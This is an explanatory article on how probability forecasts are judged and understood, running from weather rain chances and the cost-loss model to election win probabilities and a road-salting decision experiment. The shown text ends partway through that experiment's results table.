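# When exact probabilities fail to inform readers, and which ways of expressing uncertainty improve decisions

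## What makes a probability statement informative?

A probability statement gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a 2% risk of a side effect, or a 70% probability that a government will fall before spring. Weather services, doctors and intelligence analysts all issue such statements, and AI systems now attach them to their answers. Statisticians check whether the numbers match what happens, psychologists study how people interpret them, and economists ask what people gain from having them. A statement can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so calling it informative requires specifying which test is meant.

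Take a market stallholder who hears on Friday evening that the chance of rain on Saturday is 30%.

### Thirty per cent of what?

A 30% chance of rain on Saturday describes a set of days that includes Saturday, because Saturday itself happens only once and will be either wet or dry. This set is called the reference class, and here it is the days on which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. In *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, an account of work with users of the German weather service, Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) include the class in the wording by saying that it rains on 30 out of 100 days with a forecast like this. Listeners who aren't told the class will supply their own, and may take the forecast to mean rain over 30% of the city or for 30% of the day.

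The event also needs to be defined carefully. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology publishes a daily chance of thunderstorms, which is the chance of at least one lightning strike within 10 kilometres during a 24-hour period (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*). Someone who pictures a storm directly overhead is thinking of a rarer event, for which the published number is too high.

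Saturday also belongs to many classes of days. Suppose it rains on 10% of all days at this time of year, but on 30% of those when the pressure is falling and the wind is from the west. If Saturday is such a day, both figures are correct, but the 30% figure is more useful to the stallholder. Explaining why requires two more terms.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate wet days from dry ones. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as distinct properties and uses a separate diagram for each.

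Suppose three forecasters each predict the chance of rain over a season of 100 days, 10 of them wet. Ada gives 10% every day. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gives wet and dry days the same probability. Ben gives 5% on 80 days, 4 of which are wet, and 30% on the other 20, 6 of which are wet. He is as well calibrated as Ada, and he also separates safer days from riskier ones. Cleo sorts the days exactly as Ben does but gives the riskier days 15% instead of 30%. Her discrimination equals Ben's, but her calibration is worse because it rains on 30% of the days she gives 15%.

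Anyone with a record of Cleo's forecasts can easily correct for her fault by reading 30% where she writes 15%. No such correction works for Ada's forecasts, because her numbers are all identical and so don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) similarly describes accurate forecasts as free of systematic mistakes and high in information content. Ada's forecasts are free of systematic mistakes, but they give the stallholder no more information than a table of averages would.

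The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over all the days, so lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues split it into parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here means the score of the best constant forecast, which this season is Ada's, at 0.09. Discrimination lowers Ben's score by 0.01, to 0.08. It lowers Cleo's by the same amount, but miscalibration adds 0.0045, so Cleo scores 0.0845.

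### Sound, understood, useful

A probability is informative in one sense if calibration and discrimination make it statistically sound. In a second sense, it is informative only if the reader understands it, and in a third, only if it can change what the reader does.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's own judgement ("consistency"), match what then happens ("quality"), or benefit the people who use it ("value"). Between quality and value comes the reader's understanding of the number, which Murphy does not name separately. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (US National Research Council, 2006) describes a case where that understanding failed. The National Weather Service issued its outlook for the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, as two bare river levels. People in the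 city interpreted them in different ways, and most did not realise that an ordinary forecast error could leave the river much higher. The river did rise much higher and caused severe damage, but its crest was within the error one would expect of such a forecast.

Forecasters can also make a probability less sound to change what the public sees. Loveday and colleagues report that over most of tropical Australia in summer, the Bureau's meteorologists raise the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, so that a storm icon appears on the public forecast. The icon may well help people who only look at icons, but it doesn't help anyone who takes the 30% at face value.

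Murphy said bluntly that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the line approvingly and add that weather forecasts exist solely to aid decisions. That is probably too strict, since some people want forecasts out of curiosity or for reassurance, and a belief that changes nothing today may matter next week. But the great advantage of defining usefulness this way is that we can calculate it.

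### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists do the calculation with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, dates to the early twentieth century. Psychologists have since used it in experiments where volunteers decide whether to salt a road against ice.

A decision maker can pay a cost C for protection, or go without and risk a loss L. Protection costs C whether or not the event occurs. Going without costs L with probability p, so the expected loss, meaning the average over many such occasions, is p × L. Protection is the cheaper course when p × L exceeds C, or in other words when

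p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice switches.

A stallholder can rent a covered pitch for $100, and rain on an open pitch would ruin $500 of stock. Cover is therefore worth renting when the chance of rain is above 100/500, or 20%. The stallholder knows that about one day in ten is wet, so without a forecast they put the chance of rain at 10%. The expected loss on the open pitch is then $50, less than the price of cover, so they stay in the open. A forecast of 15% raises the expected loss to $75, which is still too low to change the decision. A forecast of 30% raises it to $150, so renting cover saves an expected $50.

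Both forecasts may be perfectly calibrated and understood. The 15% forecast raised the stallholder's estimate by half, but it has no value for this decision because the old and new estimates are on the same side of the threshold. For the same reason, rounding a forecast harms only readers whose threshold falls between the exact figure and the rounded one.

Over the season, a stallholder using Ada's forecasts never rents cover and loses 500 dollars on each of 10 wet days, or 5,000 in all. With Ben's forecasts, they spend 2,000 renting cover on 20 days and lose another 2,000 on the four wet days that Ben had put at 5%, for a total of 4,000. With perfect forecasts, they would spend only 1,000. Ben's forecasts therefore achieve a quarter of the possible saving, and Richardson defines the value of a forecast as this fraction. Cleo's 15% never reaches the threshold for renting cover, so a stallholder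 who follows her forecasts loses 5,000, the same as with Ada's, even though Cleo has a better Brier score than Ada. Her better score doesn't save the stallholder money because they have only one decision threshold, and the Brier score, as Loveday and colleagues point out, weights all thresholds equally.

### One forecast, many readers

Other stallholders pay different prices for cover. Each stallholder below has 500 dollars of stock at risk and starts with a probability of 10%. The savings are the reduction in expected loss compared with acting without the forecast.

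| Price of cover | Threshold | No forecast (10%) | Forecast of 15% | Forecast of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | rents cover | rents cover, saves 0 | rents cover, saves 0 |
| 60 | 12% | stays in the open | rents cover, saves 15 | rents cover, saves 90 |
| 100 | 20% | stays in the open | stays in the open, saves 0 | rents cover, saves 50 |
| 200 | 40% | stays in the open | stays in the open, saves 0 | stays in the open, saves 0 |

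A forecast changes a reader's action only if the reader's threshold lies between the probability they started with and the new one. The 15% forecast that was useless at a threshold of 20% is worth 15 dollars at a threshold of 12%. The 30% forecast doesn't help the stallholder who always rents cover or the one who finds it too expensive. A low forecast can also change the action, since 2% would let the most cautious of the four stallholders skip the cover and save 10 dollars.

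Thresholds outside the market hall vary at least as much. Richardson collects published cost-loss ratios of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Loveday and colleagues imagine a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks once the chance of a thunderstorm passes 60%. An orchard grower with a threshold of 3% needs to know whether the chance of frost is 1% or 5%, but would protect the trees at either 40% or 60%.

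A forecaster who gives only a yes or no in effect picks one threshold for everybody. Richardson measured the result for five-day rain forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought. Users with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2 saved nothing. Probability forecasts from the same centre were more useful to every user and benefited a much wider range of them, provided that each acted at their own threshold. Wilks, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, considers the probability format essential because it separates the forecaster's job from the decision maker's.

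Some forecasts are better than others for every user. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared next-day forecasts of solar flares and found that those of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than the Korean space weather agency's, whatever the user's threshold. Often, though, one forecast is better at low thresholds and another at high ones, so the better choice depends on the reader's threshold.

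A reader's threshold for acting is simple to calculate in theory but hard to establish in practice. Fundel and colleagues cite a survey of German emergency managers in which about 30% would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50%, and about 35% at 70%. In their own workshop, planners of winter road crews agreed that a 10% chance of snow was enough to put staff on standby. But when 20 of them answered a survey after a winter of using the forecasts, they reported thresholds ranging from 20% to 80%. The planners also resisted putting figures on costs and losses, because in much of their work that would mean putting a price on human life.

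The model can account for part of this. Richardson shows that it still holds if one replaces money with utility, a number for how much the user minds each outcome. People who dread the loss will then act at a probability below C/L. The model also allows for partial protection if one divides the cost of protection by the loss it prevents. A cover that saves only 400 of the 500 dollars of stock therefore raises the stallholder's threshold to 25%.

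The use of averages raises a more awkward objection. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) notes that losses accumulate over a season and that a very bad total matters more than a mediocre one. In one example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and the cost-loss ratio is one tenth. Expected loss was lowest when the system raised false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but extreme losses were lowest when it did so on 23%. Someone who protects "too early" by the simple rule may therefore be guarding against ruin, and an experimenter should have a reason for marking that choice as an error.

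### What experimenters measure

Few experiments on communicating probabilities measure how much money people make or lose from their decisions. The experiments measure a range of outcomes, which the stallholder example can again illustrate.

| Outcome | How an experimenter might measure it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask what the 30% refers to, or which of two days is likelier to be wet |
| Perceived risk | Ask how likely rain feels, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
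| Preference | Ask which version of the forecast the stallholder likes best |
| Trust | Ask how far the stallholder would rely on this forecaster |
| Intention | Ask whether the stallholder would rent cover |
| Action | Observe whether the stallholder rents it |
| Decision quality | Compare the choices with the threshold, or count what is left at the end of the season |

Research on communicating uncertainty has studied some outcomes far more than others. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, reviewed 413 experimental publications from medicine, psychology, meteorology and other fields, none later than 2020. Of these, 330 measured cognition (which the review defined to include both perception and understanding), 204 measured behaviour or decisions, 68 measured emotion and only 37 measured trust. Some publications measured more than one. Message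 format was by far the most common thing to vary (304 publications), while only 14 publications examined who was communicating. The sample is not exhaustive, because the team used an algorithm to rank the literature and stopped after 1,200 records, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it.

This literature has two limits as a source of advice. Lammers and colleagues included only immediate effects on individuals, so the review doesn't cover what people do after a year of using a format. And 288 of the publications dealt solely with what the team calls shallow uncertainty, where someone can list the outcomes and put a probability on each, as with rain. Findings about percentages may not apply to the next pandemic, where this can't be done.

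The count of 204 for behaviour and decisions also doesn't separate choices that improved from choices that only changed. Suppose a striking graphic makes a 15% chance of rain feel like 25%. The stallholder with the 20% threshold now worries more, plans to rent cover and rents it, so perceived risk, intention and action all increase. But the stallholder has paid 100 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 75 dollars, and is on average 25 dollars worse off for having seen the graphic. Lammers and colleagues describe a real case, an experiment in which the warning labels that Spanish rules require on financial products pushed participants towards choices against their own interest.

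Studies of health risks have also found that the way a probability is presented can affect one outcome without affecting another. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) describes an experiment in which drawing a bar chart of a risk, instead of only reading the number, changed how large the risk seemed to people but not what they intended to do. In another experiment, people rated animated graphics more highly than still ones but understood them no better, so their ratings alone would have favored the animation. In a third, people who used a website to build a graph of the probabilities became worse at choosing the best treatment.

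Perceptions are also easier to change than behaviour, or at least researchers have shown such changes far more often. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review of how people read single probabilities about health, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found much stronger evidence that a number's format affects perceptions than that it affects behaviour or intentions. They found only weak evidence on which formats patients prefer.

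## Why can an exact probability leave a reader no wiser?

The stallholder in the rain example knew which days the 30% described, how it compared with an ordinary day, and that the forecaster's numbers were reliable. Readers of a newspaper or a weather app usually get only the percentage and have to guess the rest. If they guess badly, they can learn nothing, or something false, from a perfectly calibrated forecast.

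### Days, hours or districts

In the autumn of 2002, psychologists asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*). Each person picked the best and the worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the third.

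About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the percentage-of-days reading. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and they most often rejected it as the worst. "A percentage of days is most absurd," said one person in Milan. Europeans preferred the reading that it would rain 30% of the time. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A young woman in Athens came closer than most when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

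When a forecast names no reference class, people assume the percentage describes what they want to know about tomorrow's rain, which is usually where, when or how much it will fall. Experience helps little. New Yorkers had been hearing rain probabilities since 1965 and Amsterdammers since 1975, while the Greek mass media didn't report them at all. Yet among the European cities, longer exposure was not associated with better understanding, and across individuals the correlation between exposure and the correct interpretation was only 0.2. Poor explanations may be part of the reason. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places", and a Berlin newspaper printed the figure on a dial every day without explaining it. Connecticut Public (2014) reported that even Vankita Brown, a social scientist who studied public understanding of forecasts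 for the US National Weather Service, did not know how to interpret a 20% chance of rain.

It is sometimes reasonable to read a 30% chance of rain as meaning that 30% of the region will get rain. On a day of scattered showers, a forecaster may be sure that it will rain somewhere and give every district a 30% chance. About 30% of the region should then get wet. But if the rain depends on whether one large front arrives, the whole region will be either wet or dry, so 30% is not the share of the region that will get rain.

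In 1980, Allan Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, and found a different confusion. Only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. Another 39% correctly chose a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area, while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Murphy's team concluded that people understood the probability but misunderstood the event it referred to. Gigerenzer and colleagues agree that the probability itself was not the problem, but they blame the missing reference class. They note that the two most popular answers were also the longest and most carefully worded, which may have drawn people to them.

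This reflects a disagreement about what a forecast is. Murphy and Robert Winkler held that a forecast concerns a unique situation, and that 30% means the forecaster values three dollars for certain and ten dollars if it rains equally. On that view, there is no reference class to leave out. But even forecasts understood this way have to be checked against many days, so a reader who wants to know how far to rely on the number still needs the reference class. In a more recent German survey (Fleischhut and colleagues, 2020), a majority again took the percentage to refer to area or time.

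Gigerenzer's team also asked people how high the probability of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% among those who thought the forecast percentage referred to days, 53.5% among those who thought it referred to time, and 50.6% among those who thought it referred to region. People with quite different ideas of the forecast would therefore act on it in nearly the same way, so misreading it may do little harm, at least when the choice is hypothetical and the only risk is getting wet.

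Assuming the wrong class can be more upsetting when the probability is about a medicine. The same article describes a psychiatrist who told patients taking Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist switched to saying that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed more at ease.

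Gigerenzer and colleagues propose the same fix for rain forecasts, which is to explain that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that it rains on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists forecast a 30% chance. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it, and it is not easy to carry out. The website of Sirmione, an Italian lakeside town, warned readers not to take the percentage as the share of the time or the region that would have rain, but then defined it as the chance of rain somewhere in the region, the answer that Murphy's team had marked wrong.

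### Reading a chance as a fact

Someone who reads a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the day thinks that rain is certain and that the forecast gives its duration. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this a deterministic construal error, which means taking an expression of uncertainty for a definite statement about some other quantity.

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013) discovered by accident how often people misread a probability range. Participants saw a forecast of the daytime high and the night-time low. A bracket beside each figure marked the range in which that temperature would fall with 80% probability, and a prominent key explained every number. Participants were then asked for the most likely high and low, each of which was at the middle of its bracket. But 36% thought the bracket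 showed the change in temperature between day and night, and misread its top as the daytime high and its bottom as the night-time low.

The researchers assumed they had drawn the bracket badly. They tried broken lines, a bar with blurred ends, a bracket facing the other way, a key inside the forecast, and a separate line joining the actual high to the actual low, but the error rate barely changed. Some people made the error even when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to do arithmetic to get the wrong answer. The problem nearly disappeared only when the researchers dropped the picture and wrote the range in words and numbers, and 94% of people then identified the high and low correctly.

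It is less clear how the misreading affected decisions. Joslyn and Savelli write that it harmed participants' choices about issuing heat and freeze warnings, but they also report that decisions made with the bracket were on the whole no worse than those made with the text. Evidently, a third of readers can misunderstand a forecast without a visible drop in the average quality of decisions.

Experts often misread probability forecasts too. In one study that Joslyn and Savelli cite, a third of professional weather forecasters thought stronger colours on a map of the probability of rain meant more rain. In another, almost half of a group of expert users, from fields such as agriculture and emergency management, thought temperatures would be normal in an area that had only a raised chance of near-normal temperatures. Many people, including some emergency managers, read the widening cone on a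 hurricane map as a growing storm, when it shows growing uncertainty about the storm's path.

Joslyn and Savelli suggest that readers replace a hard question with an easier one, usually without noticing. Thinking about one outcome takes less effort than thinking about several and their probabilities, and most people must eventually either act or not. Researchers can easily miss this error because most experiments begin by telling participants that the display shows uncertainty, which a reader at home may not realize. Researchers would catch the error more often if they first asked participants, "What does this picture show?"

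Plain text is the best-supported fix so far. Another candidate is animation, which shows readers one possible outcome after another so that they don't mistake any single one for the forecast. But in an experiment described in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020), fewer than 20% of the people who saw such animations worked out how to use them properly.

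Journalists sometimes reduce a probability to a yes or no for the reader. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer's team that when forecasters supply percentages, the press turns them into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

A reader who has turned a 70% chance into a "yes" will conclude that the forecaster was wrong if the event doesn't happen, even though a calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts must fail three times in ten. After Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 US presidential election, many people criticised forecasters for getting it wrong, though the published chances of her winning had ranged from 70% to 99%, and a 70% chance left ample room for a defeat. A designer at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, had the impression that regular readers found its 2016 coverage fairly accurate, while people who saw only the headline number thought the site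 had bungled it.

Wording also affects these judgments. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* describes seven experiments on how people rate a probability forecast once they know the outcome. If the day stays dry, people rate a "70% chance of dry weather" as a better forecast than a "30% chance of rain", though the two are equivalent. The preference persisted among people who saw both versions and agreed they were logically equivalent.

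In 2018 FiveThirtyEight began to give its forecasts as fractional odds, such as "one in five". According to *Model Talk*, an essay on that year's forecast, the aim was to show the uncertainty to readers who would otherwise ignore it. Odds in this form at least include the other four cases. But the essay's account of the site's aim doesn't show whether readers given such odds forgive the forecaster when the one-in-five outcome happens.

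### Is 35% a lot?

A reader may understand a probability and still have no sense of whether it is high or low. Psychologists use the term evaluability for how easy a number is to judge in this way. A height of 190 centimetres is easy to evaluate because everyone has seen many adults, but most people would need the laboratory's normal range to tell whether a ferritin level of 190 is good.

Probabilities vary in the same way. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, argue that people have a reference point for a 35% chance of rain because they hear such forecasts constantly, while a 35% chance of winning an election lacks context. They offer this as a reason to expect confusion but do not test it. Their example is also a little weak. They suppose that few of us would go out without an umbrella at 35%, but people in Gigerenzer's five cities wanted a chance of rain above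 50% before they would carry one.

Seasonal climate outlooks show why readers need a baseline to interpret a probability. The US Climate Prediction Center sorts past temperatures into three equally common classes (below, near and above normal) and publishes the probability of the most likely one. Suppose the summer outlook gives a 40% chance of above-normal temperatures. A reader who doesn't know the baseline may compare 40% with 50% and conclude that a hot summer is unlikely. The correct baseline is 33%, the share of all summers in that class, so a 40% chance is a modest shift towards heat.

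Printing the ordinary rate next to the forecast fixes this, as in "40%, compared with 33% in a typical year". For the stallholder it would be "15%, compared with 10% on a typical Saturday". Readers can then see that the probability is higher than usual, but not whether it is high enough to act on. The stallholder's threshold is 20%, so 15% is still too low. The ordinary rate is most useful to people who don't yet have a particular action in mind.

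### Win probabilities and vote shares

Election forecasters can express the same expectation as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. In a two-candidate race the two are linked by

chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50%) / standard error)

where the standard error measures the uncertainty in the expected share and Φ converts a distance in standard errors into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A candidate expected to get 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, is one standard error above a tie. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. The statistician Andrew Gelman uses this example in a blog post, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), and points out that newspapers used to call such a race a statistical dead heat.

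Both descriptions are correct, but readers have decades of practice with vote shares and little with win probabilities. A 60% vote share is a landslide, while a 60% chance of winning is close to a toss-up. To test how people respond to the less familiar number, Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of a US survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared the participant's views. Some saw that candidate's expected vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. The shares ran from 45% to 55% and the matching chances from 13% to 87%. The averages for the candidate's strongest forecast were as follows:

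| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a lopsided win. Across all forecasts, they were also 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win. Some mixed up the two quantities. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave roughly that number as the vote share, compared with 0.6% who made the corresponding match after seeing only a vote share.

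In a second experiment, which measured behaviour, 1,171 people each played five rounds of an election game. They started with 15 dollars, could pay 1 dollar to vote for their team, and gained 2 dollars if it won or lost 2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a vote share and a win probability that the researchers had drawn at random. A win probability 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied over a much narrower range, from 40% to 60%, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

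Westwood and colleagues concluded that win probabilities can keep people from voting, and that they may have reduced Clinton's vote in 2016. Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, replied that the paper should not have been published, because it showed that people were underconfident after seeing a probability. The paper's table does show this, though Gelman wrote that he could find no evidence of it. People who had just read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put it at 70%. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, concedes in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that win probabilities convey who will win slightly better than vote shares do.

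The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that people may read a 75% chance as 65% and still picture a landslide, while seeing an eight-point lead as a toss-up. This would reconcile Silver's view with the paper's findings, because the same readers would underestimate the chance of victory and greatly overestimate its size. Silver objected that the experiments had not tested this account, which is a fair objection for turnout.

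FiveThirtyEight's podcast hosts were also right to doubt that 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of 2 points, amounts to an 87% chance of winning. With that margin, a candidate on 55% would be almost certain to win. Messing's published code calculates the margin of error from the uncertainty in an average of 20 polls, but the win probability from the much larger spread of the individual polls. The error probably changed few answers, since only half of those who saw vote shares also saw a margin, and seeing it made no difference to their judgements. Oleg Urminsky and Shen also found the basic effect in *High Chances and Close Margins*, where people treated a chance as more decisive than the statistically equivalent margin. In one of their studies, which Gelman describes, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed a vote share of 60.5% when the forecast was 52.6%. Chicago Booth's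 *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports that people also bet more on a basketball favourite when told it had an 84% chance of winning than when told it was expected to win by 10 points.

The evidence on turnout is much weaker. Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on intentions to vote among 854 people. Westwood's survey mostly found none either, but 93% of its participants said they would vote whatever they saw, which left few people to discourage. A co-author argued that saying you will vote takes no effort, and that the game, where voting cost money, was the better test. Urminsky adds that the distortion is largest in lopsided races and smallest in close ones, the only ones where a few abstentions could matter. Gelman said he did not know whether the effect could swing an election, and that uncertainty seems right.

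Lower turnout in the game doesn't show that players made worse decisions, because turnout measures only whether they acted. Judged by the game's payoffs, many of the abstentions were improvements. A vote that changed the result was worth 4 dollars to the player, the difference between winning 2 and losing 2, so paying 1 dollar to vote made sense only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. That happens only when the odds are very close to even. Players who stayed at home when the forecast was lopsided kept more of their money. Real elections are different, because a voter may care about the benefit to millions of others or regard voting as a duty.

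Showing both the win probability and the vote share helps a little. In Westwood's survey, it cut the proportion of people who gave the win probability as the vote share from 8.6% to 2.1%, but people who saw both figures estimated the chance of winning less accurately than those who saw the probability alone. Gelman would rather go back to the vote share with its margin of error. That would stop readers from mistaking a high win probability for a landslide, but it would leave them thinking a strong favourite is barely ahead. The choice should depend on what the reader wants to do. A bettor needs the chance of winning, while someone wondering whether one more vote could matter needs the chance of a near-tie, which neither figure provides.

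### A tested 70% and a guessed one

A forecaster with a long and well-calibrated record can give an event a 70% chance, and so can someone who has just made the number up. Readers who can't check the forecaster's record have to judge the forecast by how it looks, and an exact number is not a reliable sign of a good forecast. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an early study in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wide range, but also chose the precise estimate when asked which they were more sceptical about.

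Seeing whether a single predicted event happens leaves a reader largely unsure whether the source is skilled. Suppose a reader thinks a source is equally likely to be skilled, in which case the events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, or guessing, in which case they happen half the time. If one such event happens, the reader's belief that the source is skilled should rise from 50% to 58%, because the event is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable under skill as under guessing. If it doesn't happen, the belief should fall to about 38%.

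A single outcome is stronger evidence about forecasts close to certainty than about moderate ones. Clinton's defeat was 30 times as probable under a forecast that gave her a 70% chance of winning as under one that gave her 99%. It was therefore good reason to prefer the more cautious forecaster, but hardly any reason to think that the 70% should have been 50%.

A handful of outcomes is not much better. For ten independent events with a 70% chance each, the standard error of the success rate is

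√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14

so anything from five to nine successes is compatible with perfect calibration, as Gelman and colleagues note. The same arithmetic applies to ranges. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* concerns an annual forecast whose range should miss the observed value about 4% of the time. Even if the forecast is exactly right about its own uncertainty, the chance of at least one miss is 21% over five years and 37% over ten. A critic who waits for a miss will eventually get one.

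Showing that a forecaster of presidential elections does better than a coin toss can take many decades. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagine a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly and a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the probability that the forecaster is ahead is only 37.5%, because the forecaster must be right (0.75) and the pundit wrong (0.5). That probability takes 24 elections, or 96 years, to reach 95%. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time, it would take 2,236 years.

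Forecasts for individual states look like a way out, since each election supplies about fifty of them. But polls that miss in one state tend to miss in the same direction in others. If T is the number of elections, N the number of states, σ² the variance of a single result (right or wrong) and ρ the correlation between results in the same year, then Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the measured accuracy as

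σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but does not change the second. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states provide about as much information as five independent ones. FiveThirtyEight published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but these are daily forecasts of far fewer races in a few election years.

A weather service can much more easily build a meaningful record of its accuracy. If it gives a 30% chance of rain on 60 days a year, ten years supply 600 cases, and the standard error of the observed frequency falls to about 2 percentage points from these forecasts alone (somewhat more if wet days cluster). The National Research Council relays advice that forecasters should give decision makers a "measuring stick" for judging forecasts and later report how good the forecasts proved. The council also describes how the Climate Prediction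 Center printed "equal chances" on seasonal maps wherever its methods had shown no skill. The same label could also mean that forecasters had good reason to think the three classes equally likely, so the public could not tell which was meant.

Forecasters without a track record can still say how sure they are of their figures. In two experiments on forecasts of night-time cold, *Uncertain About Uncertainty* found that people made more cautious decisions when told that the forecasters were less confident, but that the spread of temperatures in the forecast affected their choices more. Readers can therefore use both kinds of information, but a forecaster's confidence can't replace a track record, because a bad forecaster may be as confident as a good one.

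### When the number itself is at fault

Most of these repairs add or reword the information around the number and leave the number unchanged. Readers need a reference class for the 30% chance of rain, the 33% to compare with the 40% chance of a hot summer, and a track record for the unknown source that gave the 70%. Joslyn and Savelli moved the misread temperature ranges from a bracket into a sentence without changing their values. But a win probability is the wrong number for a reader who wants to know how close an election is, however well it is explained. Explanation also can't fix a forecast that lacks discrimination, such as Ada's 10% for every day of the season.

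## Do people decide better with numerical weather forecasts?

Weather offers the strongest evidence on this question because experimenters can control almost everything that matters. Short-range forecasts are well calibrated, so experimenters can use real ones and trust the numbers. A volunteer can make a whole winter of decisions in one sitting and see how each turned out. Deciding whether to salt an icy road fits the cost-loss model, so the experimenter can set the cost and the loss and know which choice was better each night. Elections happen too rarely to be studied this way, and few patients could assign a monetary value to their treatment.

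### Salting the roads

Roulston and colleagues (2006) devised a road-salting game to test whether people could use forecast uncertainty to earn more while taking less risk. Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington adapted the game for *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012). LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in full.

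In the first experiment, 304 students each managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 winter nights. They received $36,000 of play money for each of four months. Salting cost $1,000 a night. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty, so salting minimized expected losses when the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Each night they read a forecast, rated their trust in it, chose whether to salt, and then learned how cold it had been.

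Everyone saw the expected low, such as 35°F, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of days out of 100 "like this". The fourth group also saw a computer's recommendation to salt or not, based on the 17% threshold. The computer recommended the best choice every night, but nobody told the group how it had reached it. For half of the nights, LeClerc raised the average error of the forecasts from about 3°F to 6.5°F.

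The scores are based on expected losses, so they don't depend on whether the roads actually froze. For example, leaving the roads bare at a 25% chance of ice has an expected loss of $1,500, which is $500 worse than salting. The table shows the average shortfall per night compared with perfect play.

| Forecast | Shortfall, accurate forecasts | Shortfall, doubled error | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
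| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

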